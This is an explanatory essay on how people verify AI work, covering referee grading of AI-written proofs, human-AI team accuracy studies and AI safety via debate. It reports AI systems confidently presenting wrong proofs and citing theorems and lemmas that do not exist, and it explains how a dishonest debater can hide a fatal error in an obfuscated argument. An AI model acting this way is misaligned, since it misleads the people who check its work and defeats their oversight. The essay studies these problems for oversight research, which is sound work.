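Some referees asked how to distinguish minor revisions from major ones. The editors told them to imagine a mathematician from the field fixing the error, and to call the revision minor if they would trust the correction without looking at it. A correct and comprehensible proof had to be rated minor revisions or better, however bad its writing or citations.

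| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, so a reader who trusted them all would have been wrong more often than right. A few of the failed solutions were presented as incomplete. Others were presented confidently, and these tended to explain routine steps in great detail and the hard step only briefly. One ChatGPT solution quoted a theorem almost identical to the statement it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem. Two systems based proofs in probability on lemmas that do not appear in the sources they cited. Even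 a slightly weaker form of one of these lemmas would imply a conjecture that is still open.

A ChatGPT proof about a random process cited a result that holds for almost every starting point as if it held for every one, which the argument required. A panel that splits a proof among its members can miss this kind of mismatch between a cited result and the step that uses it. The editors thought a non-expert would have trouble isolating the mistake. All three referees rejected the proof.

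When referees disagreed, it was mostly about how serious a fault was. Two of them differed on whether a ProofCouncil proof in computability theory was flawless or needed minor revisions. On another ProofCouncil proof, about structures called matroids, the referees debated between major revisions and rejection. The proof relied on a "fact" that isn't in the literature. They thought it was probably true but, after a long search for a proof, agreed that proving it would take substantial work. In a third case, a referee flagged a step as unclear. Further analysis showed that the step follows from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks, which resolved a doubt that a vote alone would have left open.

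The 16 refereed proofs in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, a benchmark for automatic proof checkers, come from this batch, and 13 of them are flawed. Barkallah and colleagues excluded one system's proofs, which each had many errors. From the rest, they kept only proofs that every referee rated essentially flawless or that every referee thought needed major revisions.

The referees seem to have agreed almost completely about which proofs failed, even though 23 of the 39 were lost. If the dropped system was Momus, as its nine rejections suggest, the editors graded 13 of the other three systems' solutions as major revisions or reject, which matches the number of flawed proofs that survived. Their losses would then all be among the 16 solutions that passed, including any that every referee had marked for minor revisions. The referees rarely agreed that a proof needed no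 corrections.

The referees' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges, since they met in one room and could talk. They also knew the right answers, since the reports compare the solutions with the problem setters' own proofs. Nobody has that help with an open problem. Two of the Momus solutions were attempted proofs of false statements, which are easy to spot for anyone who knows the right answer.

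Results on the benchmark show that a panel gains little from copies of the same judge. The benchmark lists 24 errors that referees found in the 13 flawed proofs. When Barkallah and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to read each proof whole and report its errors, one reading found 54% of them, and further readings by the same model added almost none. They then had the model rewrite each proof as separate modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and check them one at a time. This found 66% of the errors in one pass and 71% after several. With either method, about a quarter of the errors reported in a single pass matched none that the referees had found. The modules divide a proof by step, not by specialty. The checker also has to check the connections between modules by confirming, whenever one uses another's conclusion, that the other's premises hold.

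Good refereeing takes a lot of time. If all thirty referees worked both days, they spent about a day and a half of expert time on each solution, though no solution was longer than 12 pages. At that rate, the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October would take more than 1,100 days of expert time and require a suitable specialist for every subject. Producing the solutions was cheap by comparison. *ProofCouncil* (2026) puts the cost of its system, which calls several AI models many times, at about $350 per problem, and the cost of a single query to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro at about $12. Abouzaid told Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* that one of the round's main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

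### Making wrong proofs costly

In the second batch, referees spent hours on a wrong proof, but the system that submitted it faced no penalty. In the third batch, in October 2026, the organisers changed the scoring so that wrong answers could score below zero, to encourage systems to give no answer when they didn't have a correct one. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) describes another double-blind review by about thirty referees, who now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately.

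Suppose a system earns 1 point for a proof the referees accept, loses 1 for a proof they reject and scores 0 for a blank. If the referees are always right, the system gains on average from submitting a proof only when the proof is more likely than not to be correct. If they accept every correct proof but also a quarter of wrong ones, it gains whenever the chance of being correct is above one in three. The penalty therefore discourages wrong proofs only to the extent that the referees catch them, and the system also needs a fair idea of when it is wrong.

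Jiang and colleagues report that referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and that a solution counted as correct if its average was at least 0.5. ProofCouncil met that threshold on nine of the ten problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on seven, and MerLean, another academic system, on four. Siege, which Anthropic supplied, met it on three and left some problems unanswered. Humanize, the only system built on a model that anyone can download, met it on none. The problems, models and scoring rule had all changed since June, so these results don't show what the penalty achieved.

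Averaging can also let two satisfied referees outvote a third who has found a real error in a proof. For example, scores of 1, 1 and −0.5 average exactly 0.5. The organisers published the individual reports, so other mathematicians can look for such cases.

First Proof (2026) found that the writing had improved less than the mathematics. Referees thought the citations were adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers had negative average scores for exposition. Poor writing and missing citations slow a referee down even when the proof is correct, because she has to reconstruct the argument and find its sources herself. OpenAI's ten answers cost $36 to produce, down from $117 in June, but thirty mathematicians still met for two days to grade the round.

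## When AI assistance makes human judges more accurate

An AI assistant costs far less than thirty mathematicians and offers some knowledge of every specialty. A judge who uses one may catch errors she would have missed alone, but she may also adopt the assistant's mistakes.

### What a gain requires

To show complementarity, a human-AI team has to beat both of its members. Suppose that both answer the same questions and the team then has to choose between their answers. Let x be the share of questions that only the human gets right, and y the share that only the AI gets right. Let g be the share of the x questions on which the team rightly follows the human, and w the share of the y questions on which it wrongly follows her. The team's accuracy is then

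the AI's accuracy + gx − wy.

So the team beats the AI only if gx exceeds wy. The human has to be right on some questions where the AI is wrong, and someone has to be able to tell which questions those are. If the team chooses by coin toss, g equals w, and the team's accuracy falls between the two members' scores. *Over-reliance*, accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong, lowers g, while rejecting good advice raises w.

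The difference y − x is the AI's accuracy minus the human's, so the condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the human 70%, and x is 10%, then y is 20%, and the team must be more than twice as likely to follow the human when only the human is right as when only the AI is. If a better AI is right 95% of the time and x falls to 3%, then y is 28%, and the team must be more than nine times as likely to do so. The formula leaves out questions that both get wrong alone but might get right by discussing them.

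### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

The first sandwiching experiment looked like a clear case of complementarity. Bowman and colleagues had people answer four-option questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter language model. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers school and professional subjects. The other answered questions from QuALITY about stories of around 5,000 words, with only five minutes per question. The scores below come from four people on each task.

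| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Confidence-weighted vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |

Participants said they cross-examined the model by asking for individual facts before showing it the question, or by posing each option as a separate true-or-false question and clearing the conversation in between. They also became more confident, and sometimes overconfident. When the combined vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

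Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts and found that cross-examination may not explain the MMLU result. People whose final answer was right had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those whose answer was wrong. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model. This would make sense if people answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. But people may also just talk for longer about harder questions, so the message counts can't show whether cross-examination helped.

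A rough calculation supports the simpler strategy. If people either knew an MMLU answer or guessed among four options, their score of 57.2% means they knew about 43% of the answers. If they deferred to the model on all the others, and it was also right on 57.2% of those, the team would score 75.6%, almost exactly what Bowman and colleagues observed.

The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, about five points too low. Nobody could read a whole story in five minutes, so people had little knowledge of their own. But they could check the model's claims by asking it for a quotation and looking for it in the text. Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy on this task.

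### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions whose answers participants were unlikely to know. The two-option questions covered surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. The researchers chose each person's questions so that the model, when asked directly, had answered exactly three of the four correctly. People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it, still below the model's own 75%. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both answers, a simple form of debate. That half scored 73% and the others 69%. The difference could be due to chance, although the arguments did seem to help on the questions the model had got wrong.

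Each person saw one question that the model had answered wrong. People answered 72 of these 192 questions correctly, rejecting 37.5% of the model's errors. Their overall score implies that they also rejected about 18% of its right answers. They were therefore about twice as likely to reject an error as a right answer, but to beat a model that is right three times in four, they had to be more than three times as likely. The 72 successes overstate how many errors people caught, because in 20 of them the model supported the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught the model in a contradiction or pieced the answer together from several replies.

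The second experiment gave people more time, better pay and access to the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without using other AI systems. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%.

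Participants in both groups became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. An answer with a wrong conclusion can still contain many true statements, and people may have counted each one they confirmed as support for the conclusion. Suppose a statement in the AI's answer turns out to be true 95% of the time when the conclusion is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong. Someone who starts out 75% sure and confirms five such independent statements should end up only about 80% sure.

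The AI's list could make this worse. In one question, participants had to choose the better of two Lojban translations, and one suggestion on the list was to check a phrase that appeared in both, which couldn't help them choose. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help.

Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was small and not randomly assigned, but the AI's answers may have pulled both strong and weak participants towards the AI's own score of 75%.

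### When the AI is already the better judge

The pattern in these experiments is common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI teams performed 0.64 standard deviations better than humans alone (Hedges' g), but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

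The second figure combines two opposite results. Teams did better than both the human and the AI when the human was the better of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Two experiments with the same design, interface and AI accuracy illustrate this.

| | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

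If humans and AI err independently, only the human is right on about 15% of the hotel reviews and only the AI on 33%. To beat the AI, the team must be more than 2.2 times as likely to follow the human when only the human is right as when only the AI is right. For the birds, the shares are 22% and 14%, so a much less discerning team would still beat the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who know a subject well are also better at telling when to trust the AI. If so, weak judges would need to be more discerning to beat the AI but would be less able to tell when to trust it.

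Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. There was a loss when people chose from a fixed set of options, as most judges do (g = −0.27), and a gain when they created something, though the gain could be due to chance. However, the results varied widely, and the AI systems were older than today's assistants. Recchia and colleagues note that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone show no clear gain or loss.

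In more than 95% of these systems, the human made the final decision after hearing from the AI. Another arrangement gives the human and the AI different parts of the job. OpenAI tried this with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to comment on mistakes in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) tested CriticGPT on bugs that contractors had deliberately inserted. It caught far more of them than paid reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took around 50 minutes per program.

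Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. They often deleted its comments and seldom added their own. This fits Leike's argument that confirming a possible bug is easier than finding one.

### Routing by the AI's confidence

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind outperformed an AI that was better than the people working with it. They used the AI's confidence to decide which questions to send to people.

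The task was to judge whether a sentence written by a chatbot was factually accurate. Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers Google's Gemini gave in late 2023 and early 2024. They used the majority verdict of three raters specially trained in fact-checking as ground truth. The AI judge, a fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. After discarding badly formatted runs, the researchers took the most common verdict as the AI's answer and the share of runs with that verdict as its confidence.

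They also had 475 people recruited online rate the sentences without AI help, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of the people who rated the sentence | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with a majority of people deciding when its confidence is 62% or less | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

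(The appendix gives 84.7% for the human majority, which would still be below the AI.)

On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Sending these sentences to people therefore corrected a net total of about 30 verdicts, which accounts for the whole gain in accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. People didn't have to work out when the AI was wrong, because its confidence showed which sentences to send them.

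Routing can't correct the AI's errors on sentences that no person reviews. About 125 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were on the 1,638 sentences it judged alone, so even if people had judged the other 280 perfectly, overall accuracy would have risen only to 93.5%. Routing also depends on the AI being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, which was true here but may not be for other systems. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones, though routing also beat the AI alone at a range of thresholds below 74%.

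### Evidence without a verdict

The people who took over the 280 difficult sentences might still benefit from the AI's work, even though the AI was less accurate than people on those sentences. To find out what to show them, Jain and colleagues ran ten experiments at the same time, with separate groups averaging 72 people. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output.

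The table shows how often individual raters were right in three of these groups. The 45% figure is calculated from the other two in its row.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71% | 61% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79% | 64% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

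The verdicts and reasoning helped raters most when the AI was right, but hurt them about as much when it was wrong. This over-reliance also appeared when raters saw only the AI's overall verdict and confidence. Jain and colleagues had warned raters that the output could be misleading. In a further test, they offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay for 80% accuracy, but people who saw the reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them.

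Quotations were the only form of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without lowering it when the AI was wrong. A rater can adopt an AI's verdict without reading further, but if she sees only quotations, she has to draw her own conclusion. A genuine quotation may also be useful even if the AI misunderstood it. Search results without selected quotations had almost no effect, so some of the benefit seems to come from the AI's choice of quotations.

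If the rates in the table stayed the same, raters would do better seeing the AI's verdict than seeing only evidence on sentences that the AI judges correctly more than about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, though, the AI alone would do better than either kind of rater, so an individual rater who sees the verdict would be the best choice for almost no sentences. These thresholds are rough, because the rates would probably differ on easier sentences.

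To get enough ratings for a majority vote, Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence experiment with 264 people. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought the accuracy of the whole system to 91.3%. However, they let people who had taken part before join this round, and compared its results with those from the first round of unaided raters, who had less practice.

By a later round, practice had raised the accuracy of unaided individuals on all the sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%. Routing reached 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw the evidence, a difference too small to be meaningful. On the difficult sentences, raters who saw everything, including the AI's confidence, did worse than unaided raters (70.0% against 74.1%). So practice probably accounts for part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. The six-point benefit of evidence in the ten simultaneous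 experiments is better supported, but it applies to raters with less experience.

AI advice can make a rater more accurate only on sentences she would otherwise have judged wrongly. As raters improve, they misjudge fewer sentences, so the AI has fewer chances to help and more chances to mislead them into changing a correct judgment. Practised raters may also have learned to find the evidence that the assistant used to supply.

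### Grading 4,802 pages of proof

Fact-checkers can judge a sentence in minutes. In the summer of 2026, a group at the Technion in Israel had to evaluate 228 submissions containing 4,802 pages of mathematical proof and more than a million lines of code. They had organised the Ramanujan Challenge, which asked anyone with an AI system to prove formulas for constants such as π. The organisers had unpublished proofs for eight of the ten problems, and the other two were open conjectures. Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, describe how they used AI to help evaluate the submissions:

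1. Scripts run the Python code and build any proofs written in Lean, a language for formal verification. They record whether the code works, what it prints and whether a Lean proof contains placeholders for unproved steps.
2. One AI agent summarises the written proof and lists its problems. Another does the same for the code. Neither sees the other's material, so a claim in the proof can't influence the reading of the code.
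3. A third agent compares the two summaries and lists where they agree, where they conflict and what problems either of them raised. It might notice, for example, that a proof needs an exact result but the code only checks it numerically.
4. A judge grades the proof and the code separately as correct, partial or having major issues.

Human experts made the official decisions on the 137 submissions to the eight main problems, excluding superseded versions. They marked 54 written proofs as correct, 30 as partial and 53 as having major issues. Sorani and colleagues then had three smaller AI models grade the same submissions with and without the pipeline, and compared the results with the experts' decisions. Each model used summaries it had written itself.

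| | Written proofs, without pipeline | Written proofs, with pipeline | Code, without pipeline | Code, with pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same grade as the experts | 66.2% | 63.3% | 54.2% | 63.3% |
| Stricter than the experts | 13.9% | 18.0% | 8.3% | 10.8% |
| More lenient than the experts | 20.0% | 18.7% | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Wrongly graded as correct | 7.1% | 4.9% | 23.6% | 11.7% |

The pipeline helped with code, but from a low starting point. Without it, the models agreed with the experts 54.2% of the time, no better than a grader who called every program partial. The three models together gave about 85 "correct" grades to programs that the experts had marked as incomplete or wrong. The experts passed only 25 programs, so the models could have given at most 75 deserved "correct" grades, and more than half of those they gave were undeserved. With the pipeline, the number of undeserved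 "correct" grades fell to about 42.

For written proofs, the pipeline mainly made the models stricter. They passed about 8% of the flawed proofs, down from 12%, but failed 36% of the correct ones, up from 28%. The share of passed proofs that had flaws fell from about 20% to 16%. The stricter grading could be useful if a person reviews the rejected proofs, even though overall agreement fell.

These figures treat the experts' decisions as ground truth, but the experts had used AI to make them. For the written proofs and all code except Lean, they consulted the automatic checks and AI summaries and paid special attention to the issues these listed. They also asked Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, about possible gaps in the arguments. They still read the submissions in full, knew the problems well and could consult the people who had set them. But if the AI summaries missed a flaw, the experts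 may have missed it too, and an AI grader that made the same mistake would count as correct. The pipeline could also raise agreement just by giving the graders lists of issues like those the experts had read. The Lean expert worked without the summaries, so agreement on Lean proofs alone would be a cleaner test, but Sorani and colleagues combine Lean with other code in their agreement figures.

Only one person evaluated each part of a submission, so nobody knows how often two experts would have agreed. An AI grader that matches one expert 63% of the time might agree with that expert much less often than a second expert would, or almost as often. The experiment measured how the pipeline affected AI graders, but it couldn't show whether the pipeline made the human experts more accurate, because no expert graded the written proofs without it. Sorani and colleagues could measure both the agreement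 between experts and the pipeline's effect on their accuracy by giving a random sample of the submissions to new experts who work without AI.

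## Hearing rival AI advisers

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding a second AI system to protect a judge from her AI assistant's mistakes. The second system wins by exposing those mistakes.

### How a debate narrows a question

In a debate, two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements to a judge. Each attacks the weakest step in the other's argument. The judge picks a winner, and developers train both systems to win. After training, developers can skip the debate and just ask for the answer.

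Irving and colleagues give the example of a judge choosing a holiday. One AI system, Alice, suggests Alaska, and another, Bob, suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks, which the judge can check. They never compare beaches or temperatures, because a debate follows only one line of argument. If each side picks the strongest line against the other, the result is also evidence about the lines they left out.

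The same method can narrow a long calculation to one line. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. In a small version of their example, Alice claims there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. The judge has time to test one number but not all of them.

1. Alice has to give a separate count for each half of the range. She says 97 below 512 and 76 from 512 up, and the judge checks that these add up to 173.
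2. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong. Bob picks the upper half, which really contains 75 primes.
3. Alice splits that half in two, claiming 38 primes in each part. Bob picks the upper part, which really contains 37.
4. After ten splits only one number is left, say 1,001, and Alice has to maintain that it is prime. The judge finds that 7 × 143 = 1,001, so Bob wins.

The judge has checked ten additions and one number. A range of a trillion numbers would take only forty splits. If Alice had given the true count, she could have defended whichever half Bob picked.

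### What the theory promises

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Irving and colleagues use such an algorithm as a stand-in for the human judge. *PSPACE* is the class of problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long the computer takes. It contains all of NP, the problems with easily checked solutions, and problems such as finding perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

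Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a debate with a polynomial-time judge in which perfect play leads to the right answer and the number of statements grows only polynomially with the size of the input.

Let H be the judge's verdict on a question q. If Alice makes one statement x, she can win when there is an x for which H(q, x) is "yes", which is the definition of NP. If Bob may reply with y, she needs an x for which H(q, x, y) is "yes" for every y. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for every". Theorists had already proved that such formulas with polynomially many exchanges can express every problem in PSPACE.

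*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to read very little of the debate. The number of bits she must read grows only logarithmically with the size of the question, so doubling the question adds at most a fixed number of bits.

Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy because it rests on premises that real debates may not meet. It assumes that the debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power, that the judge is right about the small question at the end, and that the opponent can find the flaw in any false argument. They hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but say that only experiments can settle whether this holds in a given setting.

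The premise about the judge has to hold for the questions she is worst at, not just on average. If she is wrong about 1% of small questions, a dishonest debater can try to steer every debate towards that 1%. Alice could have chosen any number in the range as her false prime, and 1,001 would fool a judge who tries dividing only by 2, 3 and 5.

### Errors that neither side can find

Bob could pick the half containing the error each time because he knew the true counts. If he had known only that the total was one too high, he would have had to guess at each of the ten splits, and he would have found the false number in about one of every 1,024 debates.

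In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe the *obfuscated arguments problem*. They had people debate physics questions in front of human judges and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

A simple illustration comes from cryptography. When a number is the product of two very large primes, a quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. Alice claims that such a number has no factors, and splits this into the claims that it has none below some number X and none above X. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. If he could reliably say which, he could factor the number.

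Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because Bob could explain to the judge why factors are so hard to find. Their physics arguments had no similar flaw for an opponent to point out. To build such an argument, a debater picks a claim that would support her answer and has about an even chance of being true even if the answer is wrong. She then defends that claim in the same way. After many rounds, she is either defending something true or has so many false claims to build on that she can easily support a false answer.

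An honest argument can look the same to the judge as an obfuscated one. In both cases, one side maintains that every step is very probably right, and the other replies that there must be a mistake somewhere but can't point to it. If the judge ignores such objections, she will accept obfuscated arguments, but if she upholds them, a dishonest critic can defeat any long argument, however sound. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, she has to check 500 at random for an even chance of finding it.

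Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify with their own resources. In the theorem's terms, the set of problems that debate can settle shrinks from PSPACE to MA, which resembles NP except that the checker may use random numbers. They also point out that experts often know things from experience, so a specialist can be right to feel 90% sure without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

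### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates that an honest system can win with limited computing power. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a human could judge. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) compare this to making a programmer document how and why every piece of the code works. Their protocol still narrows the debate to smaller claims, but Bob, the opposing debater, no longer has to find the flaw.

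Alice, the *prover*, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that subclaim. A human judges only the last subclaim. Alice gains when Bob's estimate is wrong in the direction she named and loses when it is wrong in the other.

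Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true but adds that one must be false, so the conclusion fails. Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates that Alice can gain almost nothing by challenging in this way, and that he doesn't need much more computing power than she does.

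A dishonest Bob could give the same estimates when all ten subclaims are true. Alice would then win, but she would gain only 0.1 whichever subclaim she picked, because Bob has turned one large lie about the conclusion into ten small errors. With 1,000 subclaims, she would gain 0.001.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the honest side has a *stable* argument. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the answer to each subclaim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each can be enough to guarantee that one of them is wrong. Suppose instead that the conclusion is that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two-thirds of them did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

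If Alice is honest and her argument has d levels of subclaims, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1). With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/256. If she splits a proof of 1,024 essential steps in half ten times, ρ is 2 and she is guaranteed an expected payoff of only 1/2,048. Detecting such a small margin would take more work than reading the whole proof. The method is therefore better suited to conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence, such as code that has passed many tests, than to long proofs that one wrong step would invalidate.

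Without stability, an honest Bob can still defeat false claims, but Alice may lose when she defends true ones. She needs only one stable argument for her answer, though she must also be able to answer every subclaim in it. The way an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability caused an error, which three of the authors found and corrected.

### When only the debaters can read the text

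The first experiments with people found no benefit from hearing opposing arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges read one argument for each of two answers to a question about a long story. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added counter-arguments by professional writers, who earned a bonus when they persuaded a judge. The 16 judges had up to five minutes for each judgment and could look at the story and extracts from it whether or not they saw the arguments.

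In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge. Their debaters, most of them from New York University's debating team, could read the whole story and show the judge short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Michael and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single adviser. They assigned the adviser to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

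Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same design in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their debater was GPT-4-Turbo, and they picked the most persuasive of its 16 attempts at each argument. Their human judges had completed training and a selection test.

| Accuracy of human judges | Could they read the story? | No arguments | One adviser, wrong half the time | Debate |
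|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Yes, briefly | 75% | not tested | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | No | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | No | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | No | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Judges who can't read the story have little evidence, so every genuine quotation helps them. A dishonest adviser can leave out the passage that settles the question. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges failed to get key evidence from a dishonest adviser in 52% of the consultancies they got wrong. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to quote the missing passage. Parrish and colleagues' judges already had the story and the extracts, so the arguments could add much less.

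The benefit in these experiments may therefore come mostly from finding evidence, as with the quotations that helped Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without certified quotations, a dishonest debater could have invented a different story that the judge had no way to detect. They also note that their debaters' only advantage was having information the judge lacked. This differs from the case where a judge has all the evidence but can't follow the reasoning.

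GPT-4 did poorly in 2023 largely because it was a weak debater. It repeated quotations and used fewer of them than people did. It was also unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer, with judges right 87% of the time, compared with only 74% when it argued for the right one. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as a single adviser became more persuasive.

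### Why an adviser who is wrong half the time is easy to beat

Michael and colleagues chose this adviser as a worst case, to imitate a model that has learned to sound right whether or not it is. But deferring to this adviser is useless, since a judge who always believes it scores 50%. A real adviser that picks its own answer is usually right more than half the time.

Judges in their experiment were right 60% of the time when a human adviser argued for the wrong answer, which implies about 88% when the adviser argued for the right one. If the adviser were right 90% of the time and the judges behaved the same way, they would score about 85% (0.9 × 88 + 0.1 × 60). That is slightly above the 84% they scored with debate, but below the 90% they would score by always believing the adviser. An adviser who is usually right is hard to improve on, and even the participants in Recchia and colleagues'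 study who first read arguments for both answers were less accurate than the model.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, replaced human judges with AI models, most of them weaker than the debaters, on nine sets of questions. They measured the judges' accuracy and how often the judges accepted an adviser's wrong answers. On all nine sets, judges were more accurate with debate than with one adviser who was assigned the wrong answer half the time. Debate also improved on the judges' unaided answers when the debaters could see a text that the judges could not, but otherwise the gain was small or absent.

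When the adviser could choose its own answer, the judge believed it equally often whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against that choice, the judge accepted wrong answers much less often but also rejected slightly more right ones.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used this fairer comparison throughout. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its solution. In the debates, a critic also said whether it agreed. A weaker model that could see all the evidence then judged the solution. Debate helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge, where the rate of accepting wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points and the judge rejected about as many right ones as it did without debate. A single critique worked as well as a longer exchange.

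The other two pairings showed no clear gain. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish that a critic helps only when it is better than the judge at this task. If that is true, developers could instead skip the judge and ask the critic for a verdict, but they would then have to trust the critic, whereas a judge can check the critic's objections instead of trusting it.

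### Debate against simply asking a strong model

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical of those views. GPT-4o argued from scientific sources that the judges hadn't read. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0% with an adviser that was wrong half the time.

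In the published counts, judges were right about 84% of the time when this adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If those rates held, people would do better with one adviser than with a debate once the adviser was right more than about 70% of the time. AI judges scored 69.8%, or 78.5% when Rahman and colleagues gave them human-like profiles.

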